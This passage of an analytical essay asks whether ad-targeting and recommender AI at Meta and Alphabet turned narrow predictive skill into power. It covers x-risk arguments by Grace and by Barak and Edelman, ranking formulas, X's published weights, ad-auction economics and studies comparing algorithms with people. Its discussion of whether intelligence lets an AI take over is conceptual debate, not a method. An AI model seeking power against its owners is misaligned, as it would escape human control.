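# Recommender systems and ad targeting: whether a narrow AI capability became real-world power, and whose power it is

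## The argument that narrow AI has not brought power, and the apparent exception

A recommender system is software that predicts what each user will do and uses those predictions to choose and order the items that user sees, such as posts, videos, films or products. Ad targeting uses the same kind of prediction to choose which advertisement to show to which person. Both run at enormous scale on the services of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and of Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube. Much of what these systems predict is engagement, which is user activity that a service can measure, such as clicks, viewing time, likes, comments and return visits.

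People who worry about advanced AI often reason that humans dominate other animals because humans are smarter, so machines smarter than humans would come to dominate humans. The reassuring reply, here called the optimistic argument, is that narrow AI has not brought power so far. Recommender systems and ad targeting appear to be an exception. They are narrow, in that a program that ranks videos cannot drive a car or draft a contract, but they seem to have brought power.

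1. Machines have for decades beaten the best humans at chess, and they now beat them at many other narrow tasks.
2. The machines gained no power by it.
3. If superior intelligence readily turned into power, some of this narrow superiority would have done so by now.
4. So superior intelligence is a weaker source of power than arguments about AI risk assume.

Power means the ability to bring about what one wants despite resistance. Its signs are money, control over what people pay attention to, and influence on opinion or policy. A chess engine overcomes resistance only within the game, and its wins don't give anyone money, control over attention, or influence outside it.

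People who use the argument usually leave premise 3 unstated, though the argument depends mostly on it. Mind Matters (2021), a commentary site, gave a popular version. It described how AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, won 100 games to none against an earlier version that had already defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and asked whether AI could therefore take over everything. In answer, it quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who called games "a very, very unusual thing". In chess and Go, for instance, both players can see every piece at all times. That is a good reason not to expect a Go program to run a company, but it is also a reason to doubt premise 3, since the engines may have gained nothing simply because a board game offers very little to gain. A better test would be a narrow task in which the winner can gain money or influence.

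### What Grace, Barak and Edelman claim

Two essays of 2022 often stand behind the optimistic argument, and both are more careful than the numbered version.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman note that NASA still employed human "computers" in the 1960s. A ten-dollar calculator now outperforms all of them, and nobody fears that calculators will take over. Barak and Edelman list reasons why chess and Go engines, despite a superficial similarity to calculators, are more worrying: humans no longer contribute anything to the play, the builders do not fully understand how the engines work inside, and training for a distant reward produces moves that look bad at first but help later, such as giving up a queen. They therefore do not treat the harmlessness of chess engines as proof of anything.

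Barak and Edelman's argument depends on how far ahead a goal lies. A short-term goal yields a product that someone can judge on its own merits, such as software, a bridge design or a mix of stocks to hold for a week. A long-term goal needs a strategy that unfolds over years among many other actors, and nobody can judge it until it has played out. They accept that future AI may process information far better than people do, but argue that this advantage shrinks as the horizon lengthens because the world becomes unpredictable for everyone, much as the best weather model does little better than a rule of thumb when forecasting far enough ahead. If they are right, an "AI engineer" would be worth much more than an "AI CEO".

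Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Men who ran companies with 250 or more employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, though the chief executives earned roughly three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if raw information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the scores show which people end up in which jobs, and give little indication of what a mind well outside the human range could do in those jobs.

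Their predictions about advertising are close to what happened. They expect the vast majority of AI's power to come from short-term systems, and they name marketing among the fields in which AI will pass human performance. A hugely profitable ad system fits this view, because predicting whether a person will click on an advertisement is a very short-term problem, with the answer often arriving within seconds. However, they are openly sceptical that greater intelligence brings much skill at "social manipulation", and they offer the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. If feeds and targeted ads turn out to steer people strongly, that scepticism becomes harder to defend. They also set aside the harm that humans might do with AI, which is a large part of what concerns critics of the advertising firms.

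In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists the gaps she sees in the standard argument for human extinction by AI ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). One gap concerns where human power comes from. She imagines Alice, a genius in the stone age, who may struggle all day for a pot of water, and Bob, a person of average ability in present-day America, who can get drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more because he has inherited knowledge, tools and a society full of people who coordinate, not because he is smarter. A machine as clever as Alice would likewise need access to all that before its cleverness gave it much power, and humans might decline to give it a paid position, a vote or property.

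Grace then asks whether intelligence wins out over other advantages, and finds little evidence that it does. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. People with an IQ of 130 earn, very roughly, $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Grace mentions chess only as a side point, and does not argue from the powerlessness of chess machines. She cites the gap of about 2,000 Elo rating points between the best and worst players to show that human abilities differ a good deal, in answer to the objection that humans are too alike for her comparisons to matter.

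The comparisons leave out scale, which matters in advertising. A person with an IQ of 130 still has only one job and one day's worth of hours, while software that predicts slightly better than its predecessor can apply the improvement to billions of choices a day, so that small gains add up to much more than a clever employee's would.

Several of Grace's other remarks are relevant to Meta and Alphabet. She imagines a world in which AI has little room to improve on what humans already do, where "much better ads are soon met by much better immune responses" because people learn to ignore the new tricks. She also thinks AI systems may do impressive work while the proceeds go to their human owners. Finally, she repeats the argument for AI catastrophe with the word "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power and do things no individual could,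 yet humans have so far kept them more or less in check, so the argument must be missing something. A firm built around predictive AI combines the two things she compares.

Neither essay contains the claim that narrow AI brings nobody any power. Barak and Edelman doubt that long-range planning is where machines will excel. Grace doubts that intelligence by itself beats money, allies and legal standing, but she still calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work or a small change to the original argument answers her objections. The claim that narrow AI brings no power is still worth examining, because it is the one that a single good counterexample could refute.

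### The apparent exception in figures

Predicting clicks and purchases looks like that counterexample. It is a narrow task that computers do, and the companies that do it on the largest scale are among the richest in history.

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) took in $64.6 billion, 26% more than a year earlier. An average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in September, and it employed fewer than 67,000 people. Asianet Newsable's *Meta Q3 revenue soars 26% to $64.6B, net income surges 264%* (2026) put advertising revenue at $63.06 billion, or 97.6% of the total. That is a little over $17 per daily user for the quarter, or about 19 cents a day. The number of ads Meta showed rose by 10% over the year, and the average price of an ad rose by 14%. Operating income was $13 billion, after a charge of almost $10 billion for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental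 health.

Alphabet is about twice Meta's size and less dependent on advertising. Its revenue for the same quarter was $127.58 billion and its operating income $40.58 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Advertising accounted for $82.01 billion, or 64%, according to the breakdown in ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Google Search and related services brought in $63.35 billion of that, almost exactly what Meta earned from all its advertising. YouTube's ads brought in another $11.2 billion, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026).

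Advertising's share of Alphabet's revenue, now 64%, is falling. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) puts ad revenue a year earlier at about $74 billion, which was roughly 73% of a smaller total. Advertising kept growing, but Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI services, doubled to $30.7 billion over the same twelve months. Meta is therefore the clearer example. Nearly all its revenue comes through systems that predict what people will do, whereas Alphabet has a second large business, and a search query already reveals much of what an advertiser wants to know.

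The two companies together collected about $145 billion from advertisers in three months. Meta's finance chief told investors that the company's AI spending was already producing "substantial incremental advertising revenue" through better recommendations and stronger engagement. Incremental revenue is what matters here, because it is the revenue Meta would not have earned without that spending. But the company gave no figure for it, and has a strong incentive to make its AI spending look worthwhile.

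### Four claims inside the exception

The sentence "ad-targeting AI became powerful" packs several claims together, and some of them could be true while others are false.

1. The systems are superhuman: they predict what people will click, watch and buy better than any person could.
2. Their predictions caused the firms' success.
3. The firms have political power, and not only a great deal of money.
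4. That power belongs to the AI.

Unless the systems have superhuman skill at prediction, the case is not evidence about superior intelligence of any kind, however rich the firms are. But even if the skill is real, it may have little to do with their wealth, because Meta and Alphabet have other advantages that would bring in money if their prediction were mediocre. One is the network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. People join Instagram because their friends are already there, so a rival with a better feed but none of those friends has a hard time. Another is being the default, the option a user gets without choosing, such as the search engine preset in a phone's browser. Most of the argument over this case is about how much of the firms' wealth comes from prediction and how much from these other advantages.

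Political power needs its own evidence, because a firm like Meta might have it in two different ways. Its feeds and ads could change what people believe and how they vote. Or it could spend its profits on lobbying and campaigns, as an oil company can, in which case the AI would have contributed only by helping to earn the money.

The optimistic argument, as literally worded, depends on the claim that the power belongs to the AI, since premise 2 covers only what the machines gained, not what anybody else gained through them. The power might instead belong to the owner, meaning the people and firms with the legal and practical right to set a system's goals, change it or switch it off. To have power in its own right, a system would need some goal to pursue against resistance, including the owner's. Under Barak and Edelman's workable definition, an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation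 of its past actions is that it was trying to achieve that goal. A ranking program may well pass this test for a goal like "more engagement". But if an engineer gave it the goal and can replace the goal next week, its success is evidence of the engineer's power, or the employer's.

### Weakening the prediction

One way to test whether prediction caused the firms' success is to weaken a firm's prediction, keep everything else about the firm the same, and measure how much it loses. Comparing Meta with a small social network is a poor test because Meta predicts better and earns far more, but also has more users, more advertisers and a better-known name.

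In symbols, let R(q, x) be a firm's revenue when its predictions have quality q and everything else about it (users, brand, defaults, sales staff) is x. Lower the quality from its actual level q₁ to some worse level q₀. The share of revenue that depends on the difference is

L = [R(q₁, x) − R(q₀, x)] / R(q₁, x).

If L is close to 1, nearly all of the firm's revenue depends on its predictions, and if L is close to 0, the firm would earn about as much with worse ones. Suppose, for illustration, that L were 10% for Meta's advertising. With worse predictions, Meta would lose $6.3 billion in revenue a quarter and keep almost $57 billion. Its predictions would be worth a lot of money, but most of its advertising revenue would depend on something else.

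Companies run small versions of this test when they switch off personalisation for a random group of users, and outsiders sometimes force one by cutting off a company's data. The result depends heavily on the choice of q₀. Replacing a feed's ranking with random order measures the value of having any ranking, while lowering its quality to that of the nearest competitor measures the value of being the best, which will usually be much smaller. The result also depends on whether rivals suffer the same loss. Advertisers can move their budgets elsewhere if their ads work less well on one service, but if every service gets worse at once, they may have nowhere better to go, and the firm keeps revenue it would otherwise have lost.

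A large L shows that the firm needs its predictions, but not that the predictions would have been enough without the users. L also doesn't measure prediction's share of revenue. If revenue were q multiplied by x, removing all the prediction would cut revenue to zero, and so would removing all the users, so each would appear to account for 100% of it.

Holding x fixed is the hardest condition to meet, because x changes over time. People who see duller posts may visit less, which gives their friends less reason to visit and leaves the firm with less data for prediction. An experiment lasting a few weeks measures the lost clicks but misses most of that slow decline, so it can understate the value of prediction. It can also overstate that value if advertisers or engineers would have found a substitute given another six months.

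## How these systems predict behaviour, and in what sense they are superhuman

When someone opens a feed, the service has a fraction of a second to choose from millions of posts and ads. Its most accurate models are too slow to examine all of them in that time, so a fast, rough model first discards almost everything, and slower, more accurate models evaluate the rest.

### One request through the system

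The first stage is called retrieval. In Meta's ad system, it cuts tens of millions of ads down to a few thousand (Meta, 2024). X, formerly Twitter, does something similar with posts and explains the method in the notes to its published code (X, 2026). One neural network turns a user's recent activity into a list of numbers, and a second turns each post into a list of the same length. The software compares two lists by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Training adjusts both networks so that this total is higher when the user is likely to engage with the post.

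Suppose the lists had only two entries, and one user's list was (0.9, 0.2). A cooking post with (0.8, 0.1) would score 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and a football post with (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the cooking post would be more likely to go through. The method is fast because the software can compute every post's list in advance. It is also crude, because neither network takes both the user and the post as input.

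Meta's current retrieval system, Andromeda, saves time by arranging ads in a layered index, so it can skip whole branches without scoring each ad in them. Meta reports that Andromeda improved recall by 6%, which means retrieval missed fewer of the ads worth considering. It also reports an 8% improvement in ad quality "on selected segments", but does not say which segments or how it measured quality.

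The second stage is ranking. A larger model uses the user's history to estimate how likely they are to respond to each remaining post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or hiding it. A formula combines those probabilities into a single score, the software sorts the posts by score, and a few other rules adjust the order. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of X's August 2026 code, reports that a few thousand posts enter this stage, 50 survive it and 35 reach the user. The extra 15 allow for a later check that removes deleted posts, spam and the like.

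Finally, the app logs what the user does, and the log becomes training data. Meta trains its largest ads model continuously (Meta, 2025), whereas chatbot developers usually train a model and then release it. But the log records responses only to items the system showed, so if the model wrongly predicts that nobody will like a new author, nobody sees the author's posts and the system gets no evidence to correct the mistake. X's code can gather such evidence by lifting one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in a feed.

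### Learning to give probabilities

The standard way to train a model on clicks is to penalise it for each forecast according to what the user then did. Let p be the predicted probability of a click, and let y be 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. The penalty, called log loss, is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

For a single showing, the formula reduces to a loss of −ln p if the user clicks and −ln(1 − p) if the user doesn't. A forecast of 10% gives a loss of 2.30 after a click and 0.11 after no click, while a forecast of 1% gives 4.61 and 0.01. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers little by little to reduce the average loss over a huge number of showings.

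Log loss is useful because forecasting the true probability gives the lowest average loss. Suppose 2% of showings of a certain kind lead to a click. Forecasting 2% every time gives an average loss of 0.098, while forecasting 1% gives 0.102 and forecasting 10% gives 0.149.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. When it predicts a 2% chance of a click, about 2% of those showings should get one. Calibration matters because the next step adds together predictions of different actions. If a model overestimated the chance of every comment by half but got the likes right, posts that attract comments would rank higher in the feed than they should.

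Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. Suppose half the users in a group click 3% of the time and the other half 1%. A model that forecasts 2% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide whom to show the ad. A better model forecasts 3% for the first half and 1% for the second, which lowers the average log loss from 0.0980 to 0.0954. That is a reduction of only 2.7%, even though the better model has identified users who are three times as likely to click as the rest.

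Meta reports progress in almost the same terms, using normalized entropy, which divides a model's average log loss by the loss from always predicting the overall average click rate. The better model in the example would score about 0.973. The example shows why improvements in this measure can matter even though they look tiny. It also shows how unpredictable clicks are, since even a model given each user's exact click rate could not predict which of the hundred showings would get the click.

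### From probabilities to a ranking

To rank posts, the system needs one number for each of them. The usual formula is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where each p is the predicted probability of an action and each w is the weight that the company gives to that action. Here are two posts under two sets of weights for likes, comments and shares.

| | Like | Comment | Share | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 5, 10 |
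|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.115 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Post A ranks higher with equal weights, and post B ranks higher once comments and shares count for more. The two tie at 0.14 if a comment has a weight of 2 and a share a weight of 4. The predictions are the same in every case. Better predictions would not determine which weights to use, because the weights depend on what the company wants more of. People choose them, as Facebook's managers did when they changed theirs in 2018.

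X's weights are public. Social Media Today, a trade publication, cited Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson's reading of the August 2026 code. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply about 5, and copying the post's link about 20. Negative weights apply to blocking the author (−31), tapping "not interested" (−43), muting (−59) and reporting the post (−234). If a share in the table means a repost, post B would score higher under X's weights, at 0.18 against 0.105.

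As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out, the formula multiplies each of these weights by the probability that this particular viewer will take the action. It doesn't count likes or reports, so Social Media Today misread the weights when it described a copied link as worth 40 likes, as did people who worked out that one report must cancel 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be large to have any effect. A one-in-ten chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score, and about one chance in 4,700 of a report subtracts the same amount.

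More adjustments follow the sum. If one author has several candidate posts, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. When two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply can rise from 5 to 20. Engineers still decide by hand how to use the model's outputs, although X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. That claim may well be true of the model's inputs.

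It is harder to know how closely the published code matches what users get. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers trained and ran X's scoring model on their own before the August release, which is good evidence that the code works. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought an earlier, much smaller release in January offered little help in understanding the service. The weights could also soon be out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms change them often, and that Twitter had already updated its file once after publishing it in 2023.

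### Meta's newer models

For years, engineers chose the inputs for these models. Meta's *Sequence learning* (2024) describes an ad system that relied on thousands of features designed by people. A feature might be the number of camping ads a user clicked in the past month. Such a count discards the order of events, which can matter a great deal. Someone who looks at tents and then buys one has probably finished shopping for tents, while someone who buys hiking boots and then looks at tents may be about to buy one.

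Meta's newer models process a user's clicks, views and purchases in order, somewhat as a chatbot processes the words of a text. Both use transformers, a type of neural network. When such a model scores an ad for hiking boots, it can give more weight to the tent the user looked at last week than to a recipe video they watched this morning. It can learn from other users' behaviour that tents and boots go together, so nobody has to program that connection.

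Processing thousands of a user's past events takes longer than the few milliseconds an ad request allows. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a design that splits the work between two models. A large model processes the long history ahead of time, before the candidate ads are known, and stores a summary of the user. When the user opens the app, a smaller model combines this summary with the latest activity and the details of each ad. Meta can then enlarge the first model without making users wait, but the summary may leave out details relevant to a particular ad.

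Both are part of a larger system called GEM (Generative Ads Recommendation Model), which learns from ads and ordinary posts across Facebook and Instagram. GEM improves ads mainly by helping to train the hundreds of smaller models that choose which ads people see. These models are trained to match GEM's predictions as well as to learn from real clicks. This can work better than training on clicks alone, because a click records only yes or no, while GEM's predictions can distinguish a user with a 3% chance of clicking from one with a 1% chance, even when neither clicks. The predictions can be out of date by the time the smaller models use them, so Meta adds a small component that corrects them using recent results.

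Meta says that its predictions improve in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, and that it sees no sign of the improvement levelling off. It is acting on that belief. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) says that the computation used to train GEM grew fourfold in 12 months. But this relationship means that each doubling of computing power brings the same gain, even though the tenth doubling adds 512 times as much computing power as the first.

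Meta credits GEM with 5% more conversions (purchases, sign-ups and other actions that advertisers want) on Instagram and 3% more in the Facebook feed in the second quarter of 2025. In 2026 it reported cumulative gains of 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook, along with 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook, from the sequence models and other improvements combined. The two sets of figures may overlap, since the sequence models are part of GEM, so they can't simply be added. Meta published both without describing the experiments behind them, and neither compares the models with a person. If the figures are roughly right, a very large investment in prediction brought improvements of a few percent over models that were already good.

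### How well people do at the same task

The best-known comparison, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, used data from 86,220 volunteers who had answered a 100-question personality test. A fairly simple statistical model, trained on data from other volunteers, estimated each volunteer's scores on five traits from their Facebook Likes. The volunteers' friends gave their own estimates in a ten-question form. The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends' estimates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

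The model's lead over the friends is real but not huge. Squaring the correlations shows that the model accounts for about 31% of the variation in scores and the friends for about 24%, so both missed most of it. The model needed 10 Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 to do better than a friend or housemate, and about 300 to do better than a husband or wife. The average volunteer had 227.

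The comparison somewhat favoured the model. It had trained on thousands of test results, while the friends had no practice or feedback, and the short form they filled in probably made their estimates noisier. Agreement with a questionnaire is also an odd measure of accuracy, since people can be wrong about themselves. Youyou and colleagues partly addressed this problem by checking how well the two sets of estimates predicted 13 other things about the volunteers, such as drug use and political attitudes. The model's estimates were better predictors of 12 of them.

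Yeomans, Shah, Mullainathan and colleagues (2019), in *Making Sense of Recommendations*, recruited pairs of friends, relatives and partners at a museum in Chicago. Each person rated 12 jokes, then saw the other person's ratings of four of them and predicted how that person had rated the other eight. An algorithm got the same four ratings and a database of how other people had rated the jokes. It had no other information about the person and no access to the jokes' text, so it relied on patterns in which jokes the same people tended to like. Given two jokes, the algorithm picked the one the person preferred about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for the human predictors. Guessing at random would give 50%.

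This is striking because the human predictors had much more information, in some cases including years of knowing the person. But the margin was only four points, possibly because nobody could do much better, since how funny a joke seems depends on mood and on whatever came before it. If so, we should expect even an excellent predictor to win by only a small margin.

Neither study tested a professional or measured clicks on a working website. Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) did both in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, a field experiment on a large German news site. Some readers saw stories chosen by a human editor, and others saw stories an algorithm had picked for them personally. On average the algorithm got more clicks, but the editor did relatively better when the site had little data on a reader. An earlier version of the paper found that the editor got more clicks when there was breaking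 news. That makes sense, because past clicks provide little information about an event that has just happened, while an editor can see at once that it is important. Peukert, Sen and Claussen calculated that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%.

They also found that more data on a reader helped the algorithm, but with quickly diminishing returns. We would expect something like this from basic statistics, because an estimate improves most over the first few dozen observations. Suppose a reader clicks on 20% of the sports stories she sees, and the site estimates that rate from her record. After 25 stories, the typical error in the estimate is 8 percentage points. After 100 it is 4, and after 400 it is 2.

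Meta's claim that longer histories keep improving its predictions is compatible with the German result. Meta's gains also shrink relative to its spending, and a model that predicts purchases of thousands of products can use more information about a person than one that picks news stories. Still, that result is a reason to doubt that a company with ten times as much data on each user predicts ten times as well.

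The evidence suggests that, with enough data about a person, an algorithm usually makes somewhat more accurate predictions than that person's friends or a professional editor. The lead may be larger by now, because the personality and joke studies used models far simpler than GEM and did not test predictions of purchases, about which Meta has much more data. But these studies do not show that Meta's models predict vastly better than a person who knows the user well. In chess, by contrast, the best engines beat the world champion almost every time.

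The case for superhuman speed and scale is much stronger and doesn't depend on an experiment. Someone who glanced at one ad a second, day and night, would take almost four months to get through ten million. Meta's software searches more ads than that for every request, and it serves billions of people a day. Even a large number of people who chose ads just as accurately could not do this job, because they could not answer in time and their wages would far exceed what a single ad brings in.

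Human editors reach millions of readers by making one choice for everybody. The editor of the German site could put the most important story at the top of the page, and might beat the algorithm that day, but she could not also decide which of the other stories each reader would want next.

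## How a prediction of clicks becomes revenue

Google, Meta and other large sellers of online ads mostly sell them through auctions. Software runs an auction whenever someone searches or opens a feed, and settles it before the page appears. Advertisers state in advance the most they will pay, often for a click. But the seller can only offer a place on the screen, which may not get a click. To compare a high bid on an ad that people ignore with a low bid on one they like, the seller uses the predicted click-through rate, a model's estimate of the chance that this showing of the ad will get a click.

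### The auction

The seller multiplies each bid by the ad's predicted rate and shows the ad with the highest result. The winner pays the lowest price per click that would have kept its place. If the winner's predicted rate is p₁, and the runner-up has bid b₂ and has a predicted rate of p₂, then

price per click = b₂p₂ / p₁.

Suppose advertiser A bids $4.00 a click and 1% of the people who see its ad click on it, while advertiser B bids $1.50 and 4% click on its ad. A seller that ranks ads by bid alone shows A's ad and charges $1.50 a click, just enough to match B's bid. (Real auctions typically add a cent.) If the seller instead multiplies each bid by the ad's click rate, B wins, because showing its ad once is worth 6 cents and showing A's is worth 4. B pays only $1.00 a click, enough to match A's 4 cents, but its ad gets four times as many clicks, so the seller earns an average of 4 cents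 per showing instead of 1.5.

| How the seller ranks the ads | Winner | Price per click | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Revenue per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By bid alone | A | $1.50 | 10 | $15 |
| By bid × rate, both rates correct | B | $1.00 | 40 | $40 |
| By bid × rate, A's rate wrongly put at 2% | A | $3.00 | 10 | $30 |
| By bid × rate, A's rate wrongly put at 1.4% | B | $1.40 | 40 | $56 |

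If the model overestimates A's rate at 2%, A's ad appears to be worth 8 cents a showing and wins. A then pays $3.00 a click, but only 10 clicks come, so the seller earns $30 instead of $40. A smaller overestimate raises revenue. If the model puts A's rate at 1.4%, B still wins but pays more because A's ad appears more valuable than it is. The seller can't rely on errors that raise revenue, though. An estimate of 0.5% for A would cut revenue to $20, and an advertiser that pays too much for its clicks has a reason to spend its budget elsewhere.

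When the predictions are correct, the winner's click rate cancels out, and the seller earns p₁ × b₂p₂/p₁ = b₂p₂ per showing, which is what the runner-up's ad was worth. So if only one advertiser bids, the seller earns just the minimum price, even with a perfect model. If a third advertiser joined the example with an ad worth 5 cents a showing, revenue would rise from $40 to $50 without any improvement in prediction.

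Using predicted clicks to rank ads doesn't guarantee more revenue than ranking by bid alone. In *Revenue Analysis of a Family of Ranking Rules for Keyword Auctions*, Lahaie and Pennock studied rules that rank ads by eᑫb, where b is the bid and e is the click-through rate. Setting q to 0 ranks by bid alone, and setting it to 1 ranks by bid times click-through rate. They found that neither setting always earns the most, and that the best value of q depends on whether the advertisers who value clicks highly also have ads that people click on.

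Swapping the two rates in the example shows why. If A has the 4% rate and B the 1% rate, A wins under both rules. When ads are ranked by bid alone, A pays $1.50 a click, or $60 per thousand showings. When they are ranked by bid times rate, A pays 37.5 cents a click, or $15 per thousand showings, because B's low rate makes it a weaker rival. A seller that wants advertisers and users to come back could still reasonably use the rates and accept less money today. Lahaie and Pennock prove that the total value of the clicks to advertisers is highest when q is 1, and that raising q never reduces the number of clicks.

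In the original example, a seller that stopped using click rates would lose 62.5% of its revenue. If the rates were swapped, the same change would quadruple its revenue. These calculations don't show which case is closer to real auctions.

### Overture, Google and Yahoo

The history of search advertising offers a rough test, because for five years two large companies used different rules.

GoTo, later renamed Overture, started auctioning search ads by the click in 1997, when most websites charged a flat fee for showing a banner a fixed number of times. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz explain in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* that the company ranked ads by bid and charged each advertiser its full bid, which made prices unstable. In their example, two places on a page bring 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The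 $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a place. The $10 advertiser bids $2.02 to get above it, and the two keep outbidding each other by a cent. Once the top place costs a little over $3.00 a click, the $4 advertiser does better to drop back to $2.01 and take the lower place, and the bidding can start again. Advertisers therefore had good reason to buy software that adjusted their bids for them. If only the $10 advertiser had a fast program, the seller could end up with about $2 a click, however much the top two advertisers valued their clicks.

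In February 2002, Google began charging advertisers only what they needed to pay to keep their place, and began ranking ads by bid multiplied by estimated click-through rate. Overture, which Yahoo later owned, adopted the new pricing but kept ranking by bid, so the two companies' rules then differed mostly in Google's use of click prediction. Google and Yahoo were of similar size in 2005. Google had revenue of $6.14 billion, over 98% of it from these auctions, and Yahoo had $5.26 billion, probably more than half of it from the same source.

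Google earned more from each search than Yahoo did. CNN Money's *Yahoo, still striving for relevance* (2007) cited an estimate by Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Citigroup, that Google made 4.5 to 5 cents a search and Yahoo 2.5 to 3 cents. That gap is far larger than a few percent, and click prediction may not account for all of it.

But the companies differed in other ways. Google had 47.3% of American searches in December 2006 and Yahoo had 28.5%, partly because of agreements that made Google the default on other companies' services. More searches attract more advertisers, which is likely to make the runner-up in each auction stronger. Yahoo also let advertisers see each other's bids, while Google didn't. Critics at the time pointed out that most visits to Yahoo were for email or its home page, where people don't type in what they want to buy. That helps explain Yahoo's lower total revenue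 for its size, but not its lower revenue per search.

Yahoo changed how it ranked ads on February 5, 2007, as part of a new ad system code-named Panama. According to the notice in Search Engine Roundtable's *Ready Or Not, Here Comes Panama*, the new rule combined an ad's bid with its quality, which Yahoo judged from the ad's past click-through rate, adjusted for position on the page, and its expected performance. Comparing Yahoo before and after the change is a better test than comparing it with Google, because the users, the brand and most of the advertisers stayed the same.

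The measurement firm comScore tracked a sample of a million American internet users and found that ad clicks per search on Yahoo rose 5% in the first week after the change and were 9% above the starting level in the second. A separate study of more than 500 marketers, reported in ClickZ's *Panama Seen As Beneficial to Brand Advertisers*, also found that ads got more clicks per showing, while the cost per click held steady. If Yahoo got 9% more clicks from each search at the same price per click, its revenue per search would have risen from about 2.75 cents to 3 cents, closing roughly an eighth of the gap with Google.

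This calculation uses clicks rather than measured revenue. Its starting level was a single week, and advertisers had barely had time to change their ads and bids. Yahoo may also have predicted clicks less well than Google did, in which case adopting Google's kind of rule would bring only part of Google's advantage. InternetNews' *Yahoo Advertisers Happier Than Investors* reported that Yahoo's profits fell by 11% in the first quarter of 2007, but this is weak evidence about the new ranking, which had run for less than eight weeks of that quarter. Profit also depends on costs and on Yahoo's other businesses. The early evidence suggests that click prediction was worth having, but gives no good reason to think that it explained most of Google's lead.

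### What Meta says better models earn

Meta now reports the gains from its ad models mostly in conversions, such as the 3% to 6% it credits to GEM and related improvements. If advertisers bid for a purchase rather than a click, the seller multiplies the bid by the predicted chance of a purchase, and the auction otherwise works the same way. Meta also replaced many small models with Lattice, a larger one that learns from several kinds of ads together. AdExchanger's *Meta’s Q3 Was A Net Win Disguised As A Loss* reported that, according to Meta's finance chief, extending Lattice to ads for apps in the third quarter of 2025 had raised conversions by nearly 3%.

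Meta has $63 billion of advertising revenue a quarter, so if advertisers paid the same amount for each conversion and got 3% more of them, it would earn about $1.9 billion more each quarter. But Meta might not get all of the gain. An advertiser with a fixed monthly budget might spend the same amount and get more customers for it. Meta would then benefit only if the advertiser responded to the better results by raising its budget or moving money from television or Google.

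The growth figures for 2026 are compatible with a large effect but don't establish one. The 10% rise in the number of ads and the 14% rise in their price account for nearly all of Meta's revenue growth in the third quarter. Daily users rose by only 3%, so Meta showed each of them about 7% more ads. Better recommendations could have made this possible by keeping people in the apps longer, but Meta could also have shown more ads per minute. Better ad prediction could have raised prices, but so could new advertisers or a stronger economy. If a 6% gain in conversions raised prices by the same 6%, it would explain less than half of the 14% rise, although a company that releases several improvements a year might make several such gains.

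The previous year, the split between ad volume and price was almost the reverse. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta showed 14% more ads, the average price rose by 10%, and revenue also grew by 26%. Meta attributed the higher prices to demand from advertisers, and said that growth in regions where ads are cheap had held the average down. The average price of an ad therefore depends on where people see it as well as on how well a model chose it.

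Meta also depends on data from other companies' apps and websites to count many of these conversions, since the purchase usually happens there. And an ad may not have caused the conversion that follows it.

### Whether the ads cause the sales

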